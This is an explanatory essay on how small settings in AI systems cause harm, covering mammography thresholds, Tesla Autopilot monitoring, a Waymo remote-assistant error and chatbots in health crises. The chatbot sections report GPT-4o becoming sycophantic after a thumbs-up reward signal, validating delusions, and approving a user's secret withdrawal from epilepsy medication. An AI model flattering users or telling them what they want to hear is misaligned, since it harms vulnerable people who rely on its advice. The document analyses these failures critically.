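Google's mammography AI flagged 10.9% of women on a newer model of machine and 6.3% on an older model from the same manufacturer (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). The machines scanned different women, so they may not explain the whole gap. The researchers then ran a silent trial at two London screening services in 2023, using the AI on live images without letting it influence care. They had set its threshold using images from around 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%.

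After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, and the AI's figures fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. Its AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so anyone checking only the AUC would have seen nothing wrong. Kelly and colleagues could act quickly because they relied mainly on the share of women flagged, which is known at once, while confirming cancers takes much longer. But a clinic can bring that share back to normal without finding out whether the AI has become worse at detecting cancer.

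A change of equipment can also make an AI flag too few people. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested a commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used machines from three manufacturers. The AI's scores ran from 0 to 100. The researchers first applied one threshold to all the machines and then picked the best threshold for each:

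| Machine | Women flagged, one threshold of 23 | Screening cancers flagged | Machine's own threshold | Women flagged | Screening cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 60 of 62 | 37 | 12.9% | 58 of 62 |
| GE | 22.7% | 18 of 20 | 30 | 17.2% | 18 of 20 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 21 of 33 | 16 | 8.4% | 25 of 33 |

With a single threshold, the AI missed twelve of the cancers that human readers had found on images from the Philips machines, more than a third of the total. A separate threshold recovered only four of the twelve, so the AI was also worse at telling cancers apart from healthy tissue on these images. The manufacturer told the researchers it had trained the AI mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The numbers are small, and the researchers tested the thresholds on the same images they had used to choose them, which tends to make the results look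 better.

Missed cancers are more dangerous than extra flags, partly because they are harder to notice. A clinic where the AI suddenly flags a third of women will notice the problem within weeks, because its staff can't keep up. If a clinic replaced a Siemens machine with a Philips one and kept the threshold at 23, the share of women flagged would fall from around 23% to 5%, and the clinic might mistake the drop for an improvement.

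Developers also update the AI while the machines stay the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the AI product Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations, all from one model of machine. Both versions gave their highest score, 10, to about a tenth of the examinations. The newer version gave that score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version.

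The update was a clear improvement by that measure, but it also changed the scores of women without cancer. Radiologists had called back 3,071 women for further tests that found no cancer. The newer version gave the highest score to 31.4% of these women's examinations, compared with 25.2% for the older one. A clinic that uses the score to settle doubtful cases might therefore order more unnecessary tests after the update, even though the AI was more accurate overall.

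Totals can also stay nearly the same when scores change for individual patients. Of 200 interval cancers, the older version gave the highest score to 90 and the newer version to 89, but 23 cancers gained the highest score and 24 lost it, together almost a quarter of the 200.

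## Settings for human supervision

In routine breast screening, a human reader can catch an AI's mistakes. Driver assistance systems, which steer, brake or accelerate under a driver's supervision, also rely on people to catch errors, as do driverless taxis that send questions to remote staff. Whether a person catches an error in time depends partly on settings such as how the system measures attention, how soon it warns someone who has stopped watching, where people can switch it on, and how it words questions to remote staff.

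Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated system less closely because it usually works. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a report on a fatal Tesla crash, cites a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The volunteers were supposed to catch any faults the computer missed. They caught about 33% of these when the computer's reliability stayed the same, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. The percentages come from a laboratory task and don't apply to driving, but they suggest that people watch a system less carefully when its reliability is constant, which is what engineers want.

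### From two operators to one

Uber's test cars originally carried two people, but the company had moved to a single operator by the time of the Tempe crash. The operator that night was on her second loop of a set route, and the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Video from inside the car shows her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact.

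The NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least brake. It also faulted Uber for not recognising the risk of complacency or doing enough to control it.

A second person in the car could have noticed that the first had stopped watching the road, although each might have assumed that the other was watching. The camera could have served the same purpose, but only if a person or software had acted on its pictures during the drive.

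### Torque as a measure of attention

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. In the cars that the NTSB investigated, Autosteer inferred the driver's attention from torque, the slight turning force of hands on the steering wheel. If it detected no torque for long enough, it showed a visual alert. An audible warning followed 15 seconds later and another 10 seconds after that. If the driver still didn't respond within another 5 seconds, the car slowed to a stop in its lane.

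Autopilot uses torque on the steering wheel as a proxy for the driver's attention. This can miss an attentive driver, because a very light touch sometimes doesn't register, as Tesla told the NTSB. It can also count a driver as attentive who is resting a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. Using the indicator or pressing a button on the wheel also restarted the warning timer. Fortune (2022) reported that NHTSA had found many Autopilot crashes in which drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla requires, but took no action to avoid the collision.

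Other companies measured attention differently. The 2018 Cadillac CT6 had an infrared camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's head position. Head position is a more direct sign of attention, although a driver can face the road while thinking about something else.

### Three minutes without a warning

On 23 March 2018, five days after the Tempe crash, a 38-year-old man was driving a Tesla Model X to work on Autopilot in Mountain View, California. Where the motorway divided, Autosteer followed the wrong line into the paved triangle between the main lanes and a left exit. The Tesla no longer had a car ahead of it, so it sped up from 62 to 71 mph. About six seconds after it began to veer, it hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver.

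The driver's phone logs showed that a game had been running during the drive. The car detected no torque on the steering wheel for about a third of the time that Autopilot was on. It gave him two visual alerts and one audible warning early in the trip, but none in the last 15 minutes, although he took his hands off the wheel several times for more than 10 seconds. Autopilot was set to give its first alert only after three minutes without torque when the car was following another at more than 45 mph on a divided road.

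He also knew about the fault. He had texted a friend that Autopilot had nearly steered him into the same barrier, and the car's data showed two similar swerves in the previous month. Both times, his hands were on the wheel and he corrected the steering within two seconds. Evidently, a driver can know where a system may fail and still not be watching when he gets there.

Tesla shortened the delay in June 2018 and made it depend on speed. The distances below follow from the speeds and times:

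| Rule | Speed | Time before the first alert | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, conditions at Mountain View | 65 mph | 180 seconds | 5,200 metres |
| Tesla, from June 2018 | 25 mph | 60 seconds | 670 metres |
| Tesla, from June 2018 | 69 mph | about 25 seconds | 770 metres |
| Tesla, from June 2018 | 90 mph | 10 seconds | 400 metres |
| European limit | 69 mph | 15 seconds | 460 metres |

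The European limit comes from United Nations vehicle regulations, and Tesla told the NTSB that it designs its cars in Europe to comply. The technology could therefore have warned American drivers much earlier than it did.

Even the European limit would not have produced an alert in the last six seconds at Mountain View. Earlier warnings throughout the journey could still have helped by discouraging the driver from taking his hands off the wheel. The NTSB cites an NHTSA study in which drivers stayed more attentive when a prompt came after 2 seconds of inattention rather than 7. But many very early prompts will be unnecessary, which could lead to the kind of alarm fatigue seen with sepsis alerts.

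The NTSB named Autopilot's steering error and the driver's distraction and overreliance as the probable cause, with ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor. It also found that the driver would most likely have survived if the crash cushion in front of the barrier had been working. Another car had crushed the cushion 11 days earlier, and nobody had replaced it.

### Where drivers may switch it on

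On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under the side of a lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, and its 50-year-old driver died. The lorry had pulled out of a farm driveway without stopping. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* gives the timing:

- 12.3 seconds before impact: the driver turned on cruise control at 69 mph, on a road with a 55 mph limit
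- 9.9 seconds: he turned on Autosteer
- 7.7 seconds: the car stopped detecting torque on the wheel
- impact: neither the driver nor the car had braked

At that speed, the first alert was due after about 25 seconds without torque on the steering wheel. Autosteer had been on for less than ten seconds, so no realistic alert delay would have helped much. Restricting where drivers could use Autosteer would have had more effect. Tesla said in its manual that Autosteer was only for motorways and similar roads without cross traffic, but the software let drivers use it wherever it could detect adequate lane markings. Thirty-four side roads and driveways joined the highway in the five miles around the crash site.

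Tesla could have enforced at least part of its own guidance. The NTSB noted that systems like Autopilot can already identify the type of road a car is on. It also reported that Autopilot limited speed by road type, allowing up to 90 mph on roads with a central divider but only 5 mph over the posted limit on roads without one.

Blocking Autosteer would not necessarily have saved the driver, since he could still have used cruise control and failed to notice the lorry. But he would have had to steer, which makes it harder to look away for long. The NTSB blamed the crash on the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention. It also listed three contributing factors: a design that let the driver stop paying attention, Tesla's failure to restrict where Autopilot worked, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check for such restrictions.

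### Responsibility for inattention

Tesla holds that these decisions belong to the driver. It told the NTSB that limits on where a system may operate don't apply to driver assistance, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It has also said repeatedly that Autopilot does not make a car self-driving and is meant for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel (Insurance Journal, 2024). The Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limitations, and drivers had to accept a list of conditions before using Autosteer.

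This position is partly right, since a driver who plays a game at 65 mph has broken a clear instruction, and no warning system can make everyone careful. But it treats attention only as an individual choice. A company with two million cars on the road can predict that some drivers will stop watching, even if it can't predict which ones. The NTSB cited decades of research showing that people are poor at passive monitoring, and concluded that Tesla had built a system likely to fail through "foreseeable misuse".

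In August 2025, a Miami jury found both Tesla and a driver responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver's Tesla, which was on Autopilot, ran off the end of a road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to him and one-third to Tesla, which it ordered to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

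### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA's investigation EA22002 looked for a pattern across many crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. The agency set aside 489 of them, mostly because it lacked data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot turned out not to be relevant. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

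| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | 211 |
| The Tesla left a wet or slippery road | 145 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer without meaning to, and the Tesla left the road | 111 |

The frontal crashes included 13 fatal ones, in which 14 people died. In NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators estimated how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of these frontal crashes:

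| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Yet these drivers had met Tesla's criteria for attention. In 90 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for less than ten seconds, the shortest speed-based delay before an alert in Tesla's 2018 schedule. A driver who let go of the wheel just as the hazard appeared could easily have crashed before the first alert.

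NHTSA also compared Autopilot with similar systems from other companies. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted, and Autosteer then switched off. The other systems paused while the driver steered and then resumed. NHTSA argued that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" could encourage them to trust the system too much. It called Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks on drivers' attention with a system that did so much of the driving.

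The investigation showed that attentive drivers could have prevented many crashes or made them less severe, but it didn't show whether Autopilot made crashes more common overall. That would require comparing crash rates with and without Autopilot for similar drivers on similar roads. Tesla's crash data is incomplete because its cars mostly report crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police.

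### The recall and its remedy

Tesla filed a safety recall, 23V-838, covering 2,031,220 vehicles on 12 December 2023. The filing said that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add warnings. The remedy was a software update. According to a passage quoted by Teslarati, the update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from motorways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

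Four months later, NHTSA opened a recall query into the remedy. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars, with no reported injuries. NHTSA classified nine as frontal crashes, six as losses of grip and five as crashes in which Autosteer was switched off unintentionally. Twenty crashes among two million cars don't show whether the crash rate had gone up or down, but they fell into the same three groups as before.

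When NHTSA tested the update with the driver-facing camera covered, it found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings started. Without the camera, the car has to monitor the driver in some other way, and the test suggests that Tesla had not made that fallback stricter. This result doesn't show how the new software performed with the camera working.

Owners also had to turn on part of the remedy and could easily turn it off again. For example, drivers could choose to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk, but IoT World Today quotes NHTSA as saying that this was not the default on cars updated after sale. The agency noted that Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of its stricter attention checks and the period over which they measured attention. Such changes can strengthen or weaken a remedy while every car still counts as repaired. By January 2026, Tesla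 had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of the total, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether the installed software worked, which was the subject of the query.

### When the cameras can't see

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) handles more of the driving than Autopilot but still needs a driver to watch it. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) that it was investigating whether the system detects hazards and responds properly when conditions such as sun glare or fog reduce visibility.

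Driving software that relies on cameras needs a way to detect when its images are too poor to use, and a threshold for warning the driver. Setting that threshold involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as setting one for a sepsis alert. Even a prompt warning may not be enough, because the glare that blinds a camera can also dazzle the driver, who is then less able to take over.

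According to Smart Cities Dive, the investigation was still open in May 2025, when NHTSA asked Tesla how it would evaluate the driverless taxis it planned to launch in Austin, Texas. A taxi without a driver needs another way to respond when a camera is blinded, such as slowing down or stopping.

### A remote assistant answers "No"

Driverless cars can still depend on people. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped on a two-way street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo taxi, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for it. The taxi's software then sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the stop arms were still out.

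Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four of them before the assistant answered. The NTSB's preliminary account, from March 2026, does not explain why the assistant gave that answer. The assistant may have had a poor view, or may have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading.

The wording could also have contributed. The question asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on, so "No" could mean that it isn't a bus, that the lights are off, or that the assistant couldn't see any lights. It would be safer to ask, "Are the red lights flashing or is a stop arm out?", offer "I can't tell" as an answer, and keep the car stopped unless the reply is a clear "No".

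Better wording would reduce mistakes but leave open whether one person's answer should be enough to release a car that has stopped correctly. Suppose that the car's software puts the chance that a bus is loading at 90%. Suppose also that assistants wrongly answer "No" for 2% of loading buses and correctly answer "No" for 98% of the rest. Out of 1,000 such questions:

- loading buses that get a wrong "No": 900 × 0.02 = 18
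- other buses that get a correct "No": 100 × 0.98 = 98
- chance that a "No" is wrong: 18 / (18 + 98) ≈ 16%

If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should go only when the chance that the bus is loading is below 1 in 101, or about 1%. Even if the software had started at a 50% chance that the bus was loading, a "No" from an assistant who is right 98% of the time would lower it only to 2%, which is still too high. Such an assistant therefore shouldn't be able to overrule the car alone.

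If a second assistant also answered "No", the 16% would fall to about 0.4%, which is low enough, provided the two make mistakes independently. They may well make the same mistake if both look at the same blurred video, so the second should see a different camera view or a later image.

Human overrides are still necessary because software can also be too cautious. A car that refuses to pass a broken-down bus with its stop arm stuck out could block a street, perhaps with an ambulance behind it. But while a single assistant could be allowed to keep a car stopped, moving it past a possible school bus would require a second confirmation or a clear view of the stop arm folding away.

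## Language models consulted about health and in crises

Waymo's remote assistant may have given a wrong answer because the question was ambiguous. Chatbots also receive ambiguous questions from people describing symptoms, medicines or thoughts of suicide, and usually nobody else checks the reply. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* cites OpenAI data from 2025 in which 0.15% of users had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 900 million users would include about 1.35 million such people each week, and a failure affecting one in a thousand of them would affect about 1,350.

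### The choices behind an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that generates text piece by piece by estimating what is likely to come next. After training the model on a huge amount of text, developers adjust how it answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of this adjustment. The model first learns from examples of ideal answers. It then writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and further training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Separate signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. Developers choose the signals and how much weight each one gets.

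Developers also write standing instructions, called a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. They can change the prompt within hours, without retraining the model.

The model generates each reply from those instructions and the conversation so far, so an early message can affect a much later reply. Some chatbots also store notes about a user between conversations. Separate programs called classifiers rate how dangerous a reply is, and the company sets the threshold for blocking it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that the company's classifiers sometimes underrated the severity of content and let it through. The company was adjusting the thresholds in response.

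The last choice belongs to the user, who decides what to mention and how to phrase it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the following year. The April 2025 update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. A thumbs-down is useful feedback because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

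An invented example shows how adding this signal can reverse what a model learns. A user writes that they have stopped taking a prescribed medicine and feel wonderful. One possible reply congratulates them, and the other urges them to call their doctor:

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total, thumbs at half weight | Total, thumbs at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congratulates | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.30 |
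| Urges a call to the doctor | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.10 |

Training favours the doctor at half weight and the congratulations at full weight. The preference switches at two-thirds, even though the main signal stays the same. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but it believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice.

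Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model, which ran it on stored questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI had not asked the testers to look for it. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the evaluations and A/B tests, despite the testers' unease.

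The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would score well in both training and the tests. The software that chose patients by predicted cost had a similar weakness, because its predictions looked accurate as long as people checked them against actual costs.

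The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and had not announced it in advance. It later called the launch the wrong decision, and one lesson it drew was that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned an optional early trial with volunteers.

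Adding the extra reward signal from users' thumbs ratings fits the definition of a minor technical decision better than the release does, because OpenAI considered the release and approved it despite a warning. OpenAI's admission about this training setting is unusually frank, but it doesn't establish that the signal caused the problem, since OpenAI described its account as an early assessment and several changes went out together. OpenAI reported bad answers and a risk to users' mental health, but no injury or death.

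### Safeguards in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI described a different problem, which restoring the older GPT-4o had not solved. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to suicidal intent with support and a referral, for example to the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. The company acknowledged that these safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may "degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might give the right referral at first but, after many messages, give an answer that violates these safeguards.

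OpenAI did not explain why. One plausible reason is that a long conversation contains many earlier replies in a particular tone, and a language model tends to continue in the style of the text before it. Tests that use only short conversations would miss this.

A long conversation would be riskier than a short one even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply independently has a 99.5% chance of being safe, a conversation with 200 replies has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) of containing at least one unsafe reply. A company that tests only single replies could therefore measure high reliability even though most conversations of that length would contain an unsafe reply.

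By September 2025, ChatGPT was already reminding users to take a break during very long sessions. That month, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update had cut inadequate responses by 65% to 80%. The Decoder reported that, for conversations about suicide, the share of responses meeting OpenAI's standard rose from 77% to 91%, and reliability in longer, harder conversations exceeded 95%.

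ChatGPT can now also use safety summaries, short notes that carry relevant context forward. OpenAI reported that on GPT-5.5 Instant, a later default model, safe responses in cases of suicide and self-harm improved by 39%. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. All these results come from OpenAI's own tests. They suggest progress, but the tests measured responses, not what happened to the people who received them.

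In April 2026, independent researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London reported that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini tended to support users' delusions, including when users asked about stopping psychiatric medicines. GPT-5.2 and Claude instead interrupted such conversations and advised users to seek help.

### Typos, tone and formatting

A language model's medical advice can change even when the medical facts in a user's message stay the same. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered only the style or non-medical details of thousands of patient messages and notes. They added typos and extra spaces, made the tone uncertain or dramatic, and changed or removed indications of gender. They then asked four models, including GPT-4 and one built for medicine, whether the patient should manage at home, come to a clinic or receive something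 such as a laboratory test.

The altered messages made the models about 7% to 9% more likely to recommend that patients manage at home, including some patients whom clinicians thought should be seen. Colourful language, such as slang and exaggeration, had the largest effect. The models also made more errors for women, even after the researchers removed explicit signs of gender.

These errors are likely to affect people who are frightened, in pain or writing in a second language more than others, because they are more likely to send messages like the altered ones. A hospital that cleans up its test questions before trying a model would miss the problem. The study compared recommendations, so it can't show how many patients would have followed bad advice. The four models are much older than those now in ChatGPT, and the effect may differ in size in newer ones.

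### Users who do worse than the model alone

Real users also leave out information and misunderstand replies. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the United Kingdom and asked them to identify a relevant condition and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally consult at home.

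| | Models given the scenario directly | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People using a chatbot did no better than the control group on either task. In the conversations, users gave incomplete descriptions, models misinterpreted them, and users did not always act on a correct suggestion listed among several others. In one case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words, but one got advice to rest in a dark room and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

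The participants were acting out scenarios rather than describing their own symptoms, which could have made them less careful or less able to answer follow-up questions. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a higher score on a medical exam would not show that they do, since the 2024 models could already identify the right condition nearly every time. Bean and colleagues also tested the models with simulated patients, but the results did not predict the failures with human participants, so a developer would need to test the chatbot with people.

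### Emergency triage in 2026

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested OpenAI's health service, launched that January, on triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions, for 960 responses. The versions differed in the patient's race and gender, obstacles to care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms.

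The system recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to see a doctor within one or two days. In borderline cases, a relative's reassurance changed the advice, mostly towards less urgent care. Messages offering crisis support appeared inconsistently, and were more common when a suicidal patient described no specific plan than when they described one. A classifier that behaves this way may have the wrong threshold, or it may be using the wrong features of the patient's message, in which case moving the threshold wouldn't help.

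The test may have exaggerated the problem by making the system choose one of four lettered levels of urgency. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (2026) describes a partial repeat with 17 scenarios and five newer general models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points when the researchers wrote as a patient would and let the models answer freely. In an asthma emergency, some models picked a letter for less urgent care but recommended emergency treatment when they could use their own words.

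That result makes the 52% figure a poor estimate of how often ordinary users get dangerous advice. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the repeat used different models and fewer cases. It also suggests a risk for companies that build products on these models. A hospital's booking system, for example, might require a single letter for urgency, and then no one would see the model's safer advice.

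### Evidence of benefit

The same model can help in a different setting. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians used a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their notes in the background and interrupted only when it detected a possible problem. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ clearly between the groups.

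In Nairobi, a trained person wrote the description and judged the advice, which removed much of the difficulty Bean and colleagues observed. As with sepsis warnings, the designers also had to tune the alerts so that clinicians would keep reading them.

The evidence for people in crisis is thinner. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, 30 reported without prompting that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no control group and would have missed people who quit Replika because it made them feel worse. But the reports are a reason not to end every conversation at the first mention of suicide, and someone who is cut off may have nobody else to talk to at that moment.

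### The lawsuits over deaths

The parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, the same day the company published its statement about long conversations. *Raine v. OpenAI* was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parents allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from his family and encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI sold a defective product and failed to warn them of its dangers.

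OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company blamed his misuse of the chatbot and said he had told ChatGPT that he'd had suicidal thoughts since age 11, years before he started using it. The company also claims that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The full chat logs are sealed, so outsiders can't check whether either side has quoted them fairly. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, it doesn't settle the main dispute, because suicide safeguards exist for people who are already at risk, and 100 appropriate replies would not show that the others were safe.

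In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits in California, four of them over suicides. Fortune (2025) reported that the families claim OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had in rare instances failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, but it did not connect those failures to any of the deaths.

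The California courts have since grouped the cases under one judge. The first group had 12 cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that the request to combine them described eight, five of which were wrongful-death claims over people aged 16 to 48. By December 2026, the group had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The newer cases include one over a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, and others from people who survived what they describe as psychosis brought on by ChatGPT.

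No reported ruling in the coordinated cases has decided whether ChatGPT caused a death. The reported rulings deal with how to organise the cases, including the appointment of the families' lead lawyers in August 2026. It is also unsettled whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service, which could put it outside the stricter rules for defective products. An earlier case against another company, Character Technologies, offers limited guidance. A federal judge allowed claims about its chatbot's design to proceed, but the parties settled before the court could decide them, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

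Other suits concern medical advice. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) reported that the parents of a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose allege that GPT-4o acted as an unlicensed medical adviser. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

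### Linking a death to a setting

The boy in the Raine case died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the extra reward signal in that update can't have contributed to his death. Weaker safeguards in long conversations could have contributed, but a general admission that safeguards sometimes weaken doesn't show that they weakened in his conversations, or that he would have lived if they hadn't.

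Counting deaths among users wouldn't show whether a chatbot raises or lowers the risk of suicide either. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, about 81,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered that number by 1%, the difference of about 810 deaths would be very hard to detect among all the other influences on suicide rates. People in distress may also use chatbots more, so heavy users could have a higher suicide rate even if the chatbot didn't cause it.

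The best-documented account of medical advice involves a 31-year-old programmer with severe epilepsy who died in February 2026. She had asked ChatGPT about reducing the drug that controlled her seizures because she felt it slowed her speech and thinking while she was looking for work. The Insider's *ChatGPT помог женщине с эпилепсией тайно от врача отказаться от лекарства* relays the account of The New York Times, which read her conversations. ChatGPT produced schedules for stopping the drug within weeks and approved of hiding the plan from her doctor. She expressed worry about withdrawal at least 158 times. When she asked in her last days whether to resume the drug, ChatGPT advised her to stay off it.

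The official cause of death was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Uncontrolled seizures raise the risk of this, so the advice could plausibly have contributed to her death. But she already wanted to reduce the drug when she asked, and such deaths also happen to people who take their medicine. Her parents' claim remains an allegation. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and emphasised that she had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. The company removed GPT-4o from the app on 13 February, the day after she is thought to have died.

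Even if the advice did contribute, investigators can't tell from the transcript which setting caused it. It could have been the weight given to users' approval, the standing instructions, the length of the conversation, stored memories or a classifier's threshold. With access to the exact version of the model, investigators could replay her messages many times, changing one setting at a time, and count how often the model advised her to contact her doctor. That would measure each setting's effect on the reply, but they would still have to judge whether she would have followed better advice.

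## When a death can be attributed to a technical decision

Even a perfect replay of a chatbot conversation can't show whether the person would have lived with better advice, and any claim that a small technical decision cost a life faces the same difficulty. Such claims matter because they support an argument about which decisions companies and hospitals should review:

1. In some systems, a small change in a setting produces a large change in harm.
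2. The number of lines changed, the effort involved and the seniority of whoever signed off do not reliably show which settings these are.
3. Review should therefore follow the possible consequences of a change, not its size.

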